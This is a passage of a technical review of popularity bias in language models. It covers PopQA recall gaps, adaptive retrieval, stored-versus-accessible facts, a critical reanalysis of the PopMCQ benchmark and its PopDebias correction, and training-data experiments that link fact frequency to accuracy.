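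| Suppression alone | Falls | Little change |
| Suppression with "solid" as the fallback | Falls, except perhaps "solid" | Only "solid" rises |

Activation patching could then test whether the middle layers carry information about which state the prompt excludes. Researchers would insert the attention output for "not a gas" into the prompt that excludes solids. If the output is specific to gases, the model should become more likely to answer "solid", even though the prompt rules it out. If the output carries only a general signal for negation, the answer should stay much the same. Running both tests on the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about capitals as well as states of matter, would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the training.

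## Facts about well-known and little-known entities

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset whose approach to measuring the recall gap between popular and obscure entities became the standard for later work. The best model in that study was a version of GPT-3, so the scores are out of date. Recent models still do worse on obscure entities, but they seem to have stored many of the facts they get wrong.

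### How PopQA works

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relationship and an object. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, by sampling triples for 16 relationships and writing a question template for each relationship. For example, a triple linking *Jaws* to its director, Steven Spielberg, would become "Who was the director of Jaws?" A model's answer counts as correct if it contains any of the objects Wikidata lists for that subject and relationship.

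Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, so a question about who directed a little-known film counts as obscure even if the director is famous. They used the subject's popularity because they wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would know the answer. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

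Mallen and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25% correctly. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every relationship. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

The correlation was stronger in larger models because they improved mostly on popular subjects. Accuracy improved with size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views and stayed roughly constant for less popular ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Earlier studies had found larger benefits from size, perhaps because their questions were mostly about popular subjects.

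Some of the correct answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses. A person's name can reveal their nationality, and the models often answered "red" to questions about colours. Popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about countries, where such guesses often succeed, but a large difference on questions about film directors.

### What larger models gain

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, offers a possible explanation for the flat scores at the obscure end. Li tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. In Li's account, accuracy at each level follows an S-shaped curve as models grow:

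accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

Here N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, k is its steepness, and m is the value of log N at which accuracy is half of L. Obscure facts have a higher m. Suppose L is 1, k is 2 with logarithms to base 10, and accuracy reaches half of L at 10 billion parameters for popular facts and 10 trillion for obscure ones. Increasing a model's size from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would then raise its accuracy from 12% to 88% on the popular facts, but only from 0.03% to 1.8% on the obscure ones. The models of 2022 may have been on the flat lower part of the curve for facts about obscure entities.

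Among 93 open models of known size, Li found a close relation between overall accuracy and the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that this is because nobody can work out a fact such as a founding year by reasoning, so a model has to store it. Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes some faulty questions but also some of the evidence against the trend.

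Extra training can also widen the accuracy gap between well-known and little-known entities. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports results for six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that were rewarded for associations that a body of text supports. Their PopQA accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of entities and 7.0 points for the least popular. The two quarters in between gained 5.2 and 7.6 points.

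### When to look things up

With retrieval augmentation, a model doesn't have to rely on memory, because a search system finds a relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph from Wikipedia to each question. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters then outscored GPT-3, which answered without retrieval.

For popular entities, though, the added paragraph often made no difference or did harm. GPT-3 answered 24% of all the questions correctly both with and without a paragraph, 17% only with one, and 10% only without one. It got the other 49% wrong either way. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one, but in only 14% of the cases where it did the reverse, so the harm usually came from a search that had found the wrong text.

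Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which looks up documents only for entities below a certain popularity. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about popular entities and 100 about obscure ones. Retrieval corrects 5 wrong answers about the popular entities but makes 15 right answers wrong. For the obscure entities, it corrects 45 and makes 5 wrong.

| Method | Popular, correct | Obscure, correct | Total |
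|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Look up everything | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Look up obscure entities only | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Best choice for every question | 85 | 65 | 150 |

Searching for every question works better than relying on memory alone, but it loses 10 correct answers about popular entities. Popularity is only a rough guide to which questions need a search, so the adaptive method still does worse than the best possible choice of when to search.

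In the real experiment, the best adaptive combination scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. For questions about popular entities, it had GPT-3 write its own background text before answering. Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. It barely helped models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which stored so few facts that retrieving text for almost every question worked best.

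The method needs a popularity threshold for each relationship, which Mallen and colleagues set using a separate sample of questions. It also treats all facts of one type about an entity alike, although a famous person may have a little-known birthplace. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues argue for studying individual facts as well as entities.

Search systems based on neural networks also have a popularity bias. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reviews evidence that they do much worse than simple keyword matching on questions about entities, and work mainly for entities that were common in their training data. Search may therefore fail on little-known entities, where it would help a language model most.

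*Co-LMLM* (2026) tests small models that can query an external store of facts. It uses 1,399 PopQA questions about rarely viewed entities, a selection that *KARLA* (2026) also uses. A score on these questions alone can't show a recall gap, because they include no popular entities. In *Co-LMLM*, forcing a model to look up every answer corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 2.7 points. In a sample of 45 errors, the model had searched without finding the answer in 32 cases and had found the answer but failed to use it in one.

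Larger models also failed to answer most questions correctly, even with search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions about obscure Wikipedia entities, rewritten to require more than one step to answer. Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. The extra steps may account for many of the failures, and there was no matching set of questions about popular entities.

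### Facts that a model stores but fails to produce

A wrong answer about an obscure entity may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but can't produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases for 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as known if, without the article, the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. For example, two might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other two might ask which band played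 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results, in percent, on facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above.

| Measure | Popular | Obscure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Stored facts known without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Stored facts known with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

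Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and knew without reasoning. This is about 84% for popular pages and 60% for obscure ones, a gap of 24 points. If the model had produced its stored facts equally well for both groups, the gap would have been only about 4 points. Most of the gap therefore came from facts that the model had stored but did not produce without reasoning.

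This division depends on how strict the two tests are. Passing one of two tasks with a long, helpful text is much easier than answering all four questions correctly without it. A score of 99.5% also leaves little room for a gap. The model may have only weakly learned some of the obscure facts that count as stored.

In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. This supports the claim that many facts are stored but hard to retrieve. Each question needs only a single fact, so reasoning probably helped the models find that fact rather than deduce it from others.

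Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models are now limited more by accessing stored facts than by storing them, whereas Li treats storage as the limit. They may disagree because the facts they tested differ in obscurity. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Li's hardest questions are about computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both their field and one real piece of evidence, such as a paper.

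### When models choose what to say

People often ask a model for general information about something, and precision and recall are useful measures of such answers. Precision (P) is the share of the model's statements that a reference text supports. Recall (R) is the share of the facts in the reference text that the model mentions, so the word has a different meaning here than in "recall gap". If a reference text lists 20 facts about a river and a model makes 10 statements, 8 of which match different facts on the list, precision is 80% and recall is 40%. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.53 in this example.

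Braslavski and colleagues measured the precision of GPT-5's descriptions of rivers, natural disasters and cars. They split each class into three groups with equal total page views, then had another model check every statement against the entity's Wikipedia page. The last column shows the gap when the checker could also use Wikipedia search results. Figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Class | Most popular | Middle | Least popular | Gap | Gap with search results |
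|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74 | 63 | 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Disasters | 88 | 85 | 63 | 25 | 14 |
| Cars | 77 | 72 | 63 | 14 | 8 |

The gap depends on the evidence the checker sees. Less is written about obscure entities, so a checker given a single page may reject true statements about them. But adding search results narrowed the gap mostly by lowering the scores for popular entities, which extra evidence should not do. The checker saw only five paragraphs per statement, and less relevant text may have displaced useful paragraphs, so the smaller gaps are not necessarily more accurate.

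Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the descriptions with those in Wikidata, which avoids this problem. GPT-5's average error was 10% for the most popular rivers, 4% for the middle group and 17% for the least popular. For Llama 3 8B, the average error rose from 7% for the most popular rivers to 63% for the least popular. Some of these errors may come from Wikidata, which listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of 156.

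Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured both precision and recall. They asked models to list all the facts they could about an entity as triples, then compared the lists with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. In one experiment, they divided entities into three equal groups by the number of statements Wikidata had about each. According to the project's website, *Beyond questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's F1 score was 0.085 higher for the most popular group than for the middle one, while Llama 4 Scout's score showed no trend.

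The other experiments suggest why models differ. The next table gives results for 500 random entities, and its last column gives results from a separate test on 100 invented ones.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | Statements per entity | Invented entities described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.9 | 24.6 | 0.340 | 25 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 0.300 | 38 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.1 | 6.4 | 0.112 | 6 | 91 |

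Llama wrote about no more than two-thirds of the real entities but 91 of the 100 invented ones, so whether it answered had little to do with what it had learned about them. Its recall was also so low that popularity could make little difference. GPT-5.4 wrote about far fewer of the invented entities, so its lists probably reflect its knowledge more closely, and we would expect its score to rise with popularity. DeepSeek wrote the most, but the references supported only about a third of what it wrote. If it fills gaps in its knowledge with invented details, those gaps would lower its precision as well as its recall on obscure entities.

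Part of GPT-5.4's trend may come from the prompt, which gave the expected number of facts as 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Even the least popular group was not very obscure, since every entity needed at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters.

Low recall can also reflect caution. When Claude Opus 4.6 used little reasoning, it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities and its recall was 17%. With more reasoning, it returned nothing for only 15 and its recall rose to 31%.

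### What a recall gap shows

A recall gap means that a model gives fewer correct answers about obscure entities than about popular ones. It does not show that the model prefers popular entities, since missing knowledge, poor access to stored facts, caution about answering and flawed questions can each produce a gap.

Shared names are one such flaw. PopQA includes the question "Who is the author of Smoke?", and the expected answer is Lisa Unger. Ivan Turgenev also wrote a novel called *Smoke*, but a model that names him is scored as wrong. *Co-LMLM* gives the example of *Rage*, a title that at least five books share. Suppose a model has learned every fact but always takes a shared name to mean the most famous entity with that name. If 20% of the questions about obscure entities use a name shared with a more famous one, the model will score 100% on popular entities and 80% on obscure ones.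 Its choices depend on popularity, but they are sensible when the question gives no other clue.

Ambiguous names are a bigger problem for obscure entities. Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 names that belong to more than one river on English Wikipedia, and shared names were more common among less popular rivers. Several teams have tried to reduce this ambiguity. Li excluded researchers with common names and added details such as a year or country to questions about other entities. Giordano and Razniewski had a model rate how ambiguous each entity's name was. Calderon and colleagues searched the web for other valid answers and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed. About 2,200 of their 5,000 candidate facts passed the checks, and the gap between well-known and little-known entities remained.

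Questions about obscure entities may also be harder for other reasons. Mallen and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing questions with the same template, which keeps the wording and the type of fact constant. The right answers still differ, and "Steven Spielberg" may be easier to guess than the name of a director who made one film. Abdallah and colleagues note that ordinary tests don't separate the effect of popularity from question difficulty and the plausibility of the answers.

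## Multiple-choice questions with popular wrong answers

Abdallah and colleagues built PopMCQ to test whether models prefer popular options. It contains 12,210 questions, each with several sets of wrong options. If models choose wrong options because they are popular, accuracy should fall as those options become more popular. Accuracy fell for two commercial models but rose slightly on average across 22 open models. Abdallah and colleagues still conclude that models systematically prefer popular options. They rely mostly on other measures, some of which would give similar results for a model that guesses at random.

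### Six versions of each question

The questions come from four existing datasets: 9,584 from EntityQuestions, 1,050 from Natural Questions, 702 from WebQuestions and 874 from MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, with instructions to mix well-known, moderately known and obscure names. Abdallah and colleagues measured each option's popularity by dividing its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 by those of the most viewed option in the same question, so the highest popularity is always 1.

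They then made six versions of each question. The last column gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the 22 open models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Version | Wrong options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Three picked at random | 42.5 |
| All more popular | The three most popular, all above the right answer | 43.8 |
| Graded | One high, one medium and one low, all above the right answer | 42.4 |
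| One famous | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1 |
| All less popular | Three below the right answer | 43.3 |
| None of the above | The most popular and the two least popular | 14.5 |

In the last version the right answer is "None of the above". In the others it stays the same.

For the question about Marie de' Medici, Marguerite of Valois can be an option in the "all more popular" version but not in the "all less popular" one. If a model got only the "all less popular" version right, the reason could be Marguerite's fame or her marriage to Henry IV, which makes her a tempting answer regardless of how many people read about her.

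The "all less popular" version includes some wrong options that are more popular than the right answer. When GPT-4o's list had too few obscure names, Abdallah and colleagues used random wrong options instead, and this seems to have happened often. On MuSiQue, 21 of the 22 models chose options that were on average slightly more popular than the right answer, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. Comparisons with this version therefore probably understate any effect of popularity.

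### What happened to accuracy

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly when the wrong options were random, 58.7% when they were all more popular than the right answer, and 67.3% when they were all less popular. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. A preference for popular answers would produce this pattern, and these results are the study's best evidence for such a preference.

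Llama 3 8B hardly changed. On MuSiQue it scored 44.9%, 45.5% and 44.9%. For the open models as a group, the direction depended on the dataset. These averages, in percent, are calculated from the published results:

| Dataset | Random | All more popular | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 44.9 | 51.0 | 44.6 |
| Natural Questions | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| MuSiQue | 35.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
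| WebQuestions | 46.3 | 42.6 | 47.2 |

Popular wrong options made questions from EntityQuestions about 6 points easier and questions from WebQuestions about 4 points harder. Only the WebQuestions result matches the pattern seen in Claude and Gemini.

Abdallah and colleagues attribute the gains to famous but irrelevant options, which are easy to rule out. GPT-4o's own plausibility ratings give this explanation little support. It rated popular wrong answers slightly more plausible than obscure ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 in each dataset. Some famous names could still have been easy to reject despite this overall trend.

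The recall gap suggests another explanation, which the study did not test. Models recall more facts about famous people, which may make famous people easier to rule out. A model that recalls where Einstein was born can reject him as the answer to a question about someone born in Chile, but it may not recall where an obscure chemist was born.

### When no name is right

In the "none of the above" version, the open models averaged 14.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but their scores varied widely. DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored between 62% and 78% on the four datasets, while Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters stayed below 0.5% on all of them. A high score may only mean that a model tends to choose "None of the above", whether or not it is correct. Testing this would require questions where that option is wrong.

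The version with "None of the above" as an option is more useful for measuring popularity bias. Some models almost never chose that option, so they were effectively choosing among three wrong names, one famous and two obscure. If they had chosen at random among the three, they would have picked the famous name 33% of the time.

The published results make it possible to estimate how often these models chose it. On MuSiQue, the options chosen by Llama 3.2 3B had an average popularity of 0.485. The famous name has a popularity of 1, and the obscure names seem to have averaged about 0.05. If f is the share of choices that went to the famous name, then f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.485, so f is about 0.46. The same calculation gives these estimates, in percent, for the three models that chose "None of the above" less than 1% of the time on every dataset:

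| Model | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions | MuSiQue | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 33 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36 | 47 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30 | 41 | 46 | 49 |

Falcon chose almost evenly, as expected, since it also scored close to chance on the other versions. The two Llama models clearly favoured the famous name on three of the datasets, but showed little or no preference for it on EntityQuestions, where popular wrong options made the questions easier. Plausibility may explain some of the preference for famous names, but knowledge of the right answer can't, because the right name wasn't among the options. For these two small models, this result is better evidence of a popularity preference than their accuracy is.

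### Measures that a random guesser would fail

The study's main measure of bias is a rank correlation between whether the model's choice was right and how popular that choice was. A negative value means that popular choices tended to be wrong. When every wrong option was more popular than the right answer, the correlation averaged −0.88, which Abdallah and colleagues treat as a sign of strong bias.

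The design of this version would produce a strong negative correlation even without bias. Suppose a model guesses on four invented questions, each with wrong options of popularity 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and a right answer of popularity 0.2. On average, it will pick each kind of option once:

| Question | Popularity of the choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | no |
| 2 | 0.8 | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | no |
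| 4 | 0.2 | yes |

The model's guesses did not depend on popularity, but the rank correlation is −0.77 because the only correct choice is also the least popular. If the correct choice were the most popular, the same model would get +0.77. Abdallah and colleagues see this change of sign as proof that popularity drives the errors, but guessing without regard to popularity also produces it.

For a large number of questions, the effect of the design depends only on accuracy. If every correct choice is less popular than every wrong one and no two choices are equally popular, a model with accuracy p has a correlation of

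ρ = −√(3p(1 − p)).

Llama 3 8B has an accuracy of 45.5% on MuSiQue, for which the formula gives a correlation of −0.86, compared with the reported −0.87. Real data do not meet either condition exactly. Ties are common because the most popular option always scores 1, and they push the correlation closer to −1. The correlation moves towards zero when right answers are more popular than the wrong choices on other questions.

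The formula also casts doubt on the finding that larger models are as biased as smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 37.4% with 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% with 32 billion, while the correlation only moved from −0.895 to −0.845. The formula gives −0.84 and −0.86 for these accuracies, so the correlation would have stayed almost constant whether or not the larger models had a weaker preference.

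A second measure, the high-popularity selection rate, is the share of choices that rank in the more popular half of the four options. On questions where the right answer is the least popular option, every such choice is an error, so the rate can't be higher than the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 41.3% of these questions wrong, yet its reported rate is 50.5%.

The rates for open models are also hard to believe. Falcon's accuracy on MuSiQue was 26.1%, close to chance, and its reported rate was 70.7%, which leaves only 3.2% of its choices for the third most popular option. A model drawn to popular names is unlikely to choose the least popular option, which is the correct one, eight times as often as the third most popular. Ties in popularity, or a different definition from the one in the paper, might explain Falcon's figures, but ties can't explain Claude's figure.

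According to the paper's abstract, models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in this version. The published average over all 22 models and four datasets is 53.6%. The 66% figure can't be the average for the open models either, because they were wrong only 56% of the time on average. It matches the rate for one model on one dataset, DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue. Every wrong answer is more popular than the correct one, so a random guesser would choose a more popular answer 75% of the time.

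A fairer measure would be the share of a model's errors in which it chose the most popular of the three wrong options. By chance, this share would be one in three, whatever the model's accuracy. The study does not report this figure.

### Answers the models already knew

Abdallah and colleagues also tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of the errors. They asked five models the MuSiQue questions without options, kept the ones each model answered correctly, and then tested it on those questions with wrong options that were all more popular than the correct answer. The models got only about half of them right, and they chose a more popular option in 99.8% of their errors.

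The 99.8% figure is uninformative because every wrong option in this version is more popular than the right answer. Any error therefore picks a more popular option, and the figure should be 100%. Some of the individual percentages are also impossible. Llama 3 8B made 131 errors on the questions it knew, so one exception would lower its share to 99.2%, but the reported share is 99.6%.

To attribute the loss of known answers to popularity, we would need to know how the models did on the same questions with random wrong options, which Abdallah and colleagues do not report. Their other results allow a rough check. If a model knows 38.5% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it should score 38.5 + 61.5/4, or about 54%. The third column of the next table gives this expected score for each model. All figures are percentages.

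| Model | Correct without options | Expected with options | Actual, random | Actual, all more popular | Known answers, all more popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 54 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8 | 52 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.2 | 45 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Phi-4 | 45.0 | 59 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29.5 | 47 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 42.0 |

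All five models scored 9 to 16 points below expectation with random wrong options, and making those options more popular did not lower scores further. In both versions, the models probably missed many questions they knew the answers to. The random options were not perfectly neutral, since many were also more popular than the right answer. Still, if popularity were the main cause, scores should have been noticeably lower with the most popular options.

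The multiple-choice format may account for some of the lost accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* tested 20 models and found that they tend to choose particular option letters, such as "A", regardless of the option's content. It also introduced PriDe, a method that estimates this bias and removes it. But when Abdallah and colleagues applied PriDe to four of the five models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points, so a bias toward certain letters can't explain most of the loss.

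A second check, comparing versions of the same questions, found that 29.1% of the errors models made when all the wrong options were more popular were on questions that the same model got right in the "all less popular" version. Abdallah and colleagues take this as confirmation that ignorance alone cannot explain many of the errors. But a model that knew nothing and guessed afresh each time would, on a second attempt, correctly answer 25% of the questions it had missed. The models' overall accuracies also imply that more answers changed in the opposite direction. About 20% of all answers were right when the wrong options were more popular but wrong in the "all less popular" version, compared with 14.8% that changed the other way.

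### Popularity and overconfidence

A model is overconfident if the probability it gives its answers is higher than the share that are right. Abdallah and colleagues report that models are especially overconfident when they choose popular options. When all the wrong options for MuSiQue questions were more popular than the right answer, models gave an average probability of 51.6% to choices with a popularity above 0.7, but only 2.7% of those choices were right.

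Again, the low accuracy follows largely from the design. The right answer is the least popular of the four options, so its popularity is rarely above 0.7, and almost any choice above that level has to be wrong. The models' confidence did not depend much on popularity, averaging between 52% and 57% for obscure, middling and popular choices.

If popular wrong options caused overconfidence, it should be greater when they are present. On EntityQuestions the opposite happened. The table shows the results in percent for two models:

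| Model and version | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, random | 81.0 | 57.3 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, all more popular | 83.6 | 64.2 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, random | 82.5 | 32.7 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all more popular | 82.6 | 38.0 | 44.6 |

Both models were overconfident in both versions, but less so when the wrong options were popular, because their accuracy rose while their confidence barely changed. On WebQuestions, however, Llama's accuracy fell with popular wrong options, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 28.6 to 32.4 points. Its confidence changed by no more than 3 points between versions in either dataset. The models seem to have been badly calibrated in general, and popularity affected the size of the error mainly by making questions easier or harder.

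### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias. It assumes that part of an option's probability comes from a popularity prior, a tendency to favour a well-known name before considering the question. Dividing each probability by this prior should leave the part that depends on the question. In practice, the method multiplies each probability by a weight that does a similar job without dividing by very small numbers:

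weight = 1 − b × popularity

Here b is the estimated strength of the bias. The method then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take an invented question where b is 0.7 and D is the right answer:

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.116 | 0.21 |
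| C | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.108 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.215 | 0.38 |

The model first favours A, the famous option, and switches to D after the correction. A last step moves all four probabilities closer to 25% to reduce overconfidence. This normally leaves their order unchanged.

If A had been the right answer, the same correction would have replaced it with a wrong one, so whether the correction helps depends on b. The method estimates b for each question with a small statistical model, based on how the options vary in popularity, the popularity and rank of the language model's choice, and the language model's confidence. Abdallah and colleagues fit the statistical model on 10% of the questions, using the right answers, to predict how much more popular the language model's choice is than the right answer.

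When every wrong option was more popular than the correct answer, PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. The largest gain was 54.1 points, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue. When every wrong option was less popular, accuracy rose only from 43.3% to 45.8%, which Abdallah and colleagues take as evidence that the method preserves helpful uses of popularity.

The large gains have a simpler explanation, which is that the right answer in the "all more popular" version is always the least popular option. Anyone who always chose that option would score 100% without reading the question, and a method that shifts probability towards unpopular options can raise scores in the same way. Falcon 7B scored 26.5% on this version, barely better than guessing, and 76.2% after the PopDebias correction. PopDebias adds no knowledge about the questions, so most of that gain must come from the way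 the researchers chose the options.

Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 49.6% on the version with random wrong options, which is a better guide to how the method would do elsewhere. Even this gain may depend on the dataset, because PopMCQ includes only questions for which GPT-4o had suggested at least three wrong answers more popular than the right one. This rules out questions with the most famous right answers. In EntityQuestions and MuSiQue, about half the right answers had a popularity below 0.1.

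Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect. The next table gives accuracy in percent on MuSiQue when every wrong option is more popular than the correct one. One prompt included a warning that popular options might be wrong, and another included an instruction to think through each option.

| Model | Standard | Warning | Step by step | PopDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 67.0 |
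| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 37.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.6 | 35.2 | 36.7 | 54.3 |
| Phi-4 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 74.0 |

The step-by-step prompt was probably not a fair test of reasoning. It ends with "Answer:", and the standard scoring method reads the probabilities of the four letters at that point, before the model can write out any steps. Reasoning helped models recover obscure facts in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, so it might help here if models could reason before answering.

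PopDebias also needs page views for the options, a set of questions with known answers, and the probability of every option. Many commercial services return only text, so the method would need changes to work with them.

### When popularity is a useful clue

In ordinary tests, choosing the better-known option can be a sensible way to guess. *The Role of the Availability Heuristic in Multiple-Choice Answering Behaviour* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) measured how common the concepts in each option are in large collections of text. In three large sets of questions, the right answers were more common than the wrong ones. With Wikipedia as the collection, always choosing the most common option scored 13.5% to 32.9% above random guessing. The pattern was similar for options written by language models and those written by experts.

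PopMCQ reverses this relationship in most of its versions. A model that has learned to guess the better-known option would do well on the tests that Zotos and colleagues studied and badly on PopMCQ. A correction tuned on PopMCQ could make such a model worse on ordinary tests. The habit counts as a bias only on tests where popularity is not a reason to choose an option.

One way to isolate a model's preference for famous names would be to remove the question and show only the answer options. Cao, Pan and colleagues report in *Does Question Really Matter?* that many models score well above chance on multiple-choice tests under this condition. Running PopMCQ without the questions would show how often a model picks the famous name from the options alone. Comparing those choices with its answers to the full questions would show how far the question overrides the preference.

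## Tracing the preference for popular entities to the training text

Training texts mention popular entities more often, which is one explanation for both the recall gap and popularity preference. Experiments support this explanation well for the recall gap but less well for popularity preference, partly because the largest study measured which entities a model judges to be popular, not which ones it favours.

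### Counting and removing documents

To test this explanation, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question and compared the counts with models' accuracy. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. The team found them by running an entity-recognition program over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

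The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when 10 training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Counting documents by the subject alone or the answer alone predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. Even when an entity is famous, a model seems to learn a fact about it from texts that connect it to the answer.

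The counts are rough. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

The correlation also doesn't show that the documents caused the correct answers, because questions about rarely mentioned facts could be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by testing people, who were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But these people were given a text containing the answer, so their results suggest that the questions were not harder to understand. The answers could still have been harder to guess without the text.

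The team therefore trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they took 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents and only slightly worse on those that had few.

This is better evidence of a cause because both models answer the same questions. If people can easily guess that Dante was born in Florence, or if the question is unusually clear, that is equally true for both models, so a difference in their accuracy has to come from the training.

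However, the deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those questions too. They could have measured that decline by also testing similar questions whose documents remained.

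The experiment also gives little information about how many documents a model needs, because the team deleted all the documents for a question, never just half or a tenth of them. The smaller drop for rare facts was inevitable, since a model that answers only 5% of such questions correctly can't lose more than 5 percentage points.

### Adding copies at random

In a later experiment that avoids most of these problems, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) added text to the training data instead of removing it. They took questions from several tests, including PopQA, and randomly assigned each to appear with its answer between 0 and 256 times. Because of the random assignment, questions with many copies should be no easier, on average, than those with few. All the added text, which also included biographies and book passages, made up only 0.08% of the smaller of two training sets.

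In models trained on that 100-billion-token set, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA. More copies raised it further, and an 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than a 1-billion-parameter model. When the training set had 500 billion tokens, accuracy generally rose more slowly with the number of copies. Accuracy therefore depends on how often a fact appears relative to the rest of the text, as well as on the raw count.

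The effect of a mention also depends on when it occurs in training. Models that received the added texts only in the first quarter did not retain them to the end, so a model could retain more about one entity than about another with the same number of mentions.

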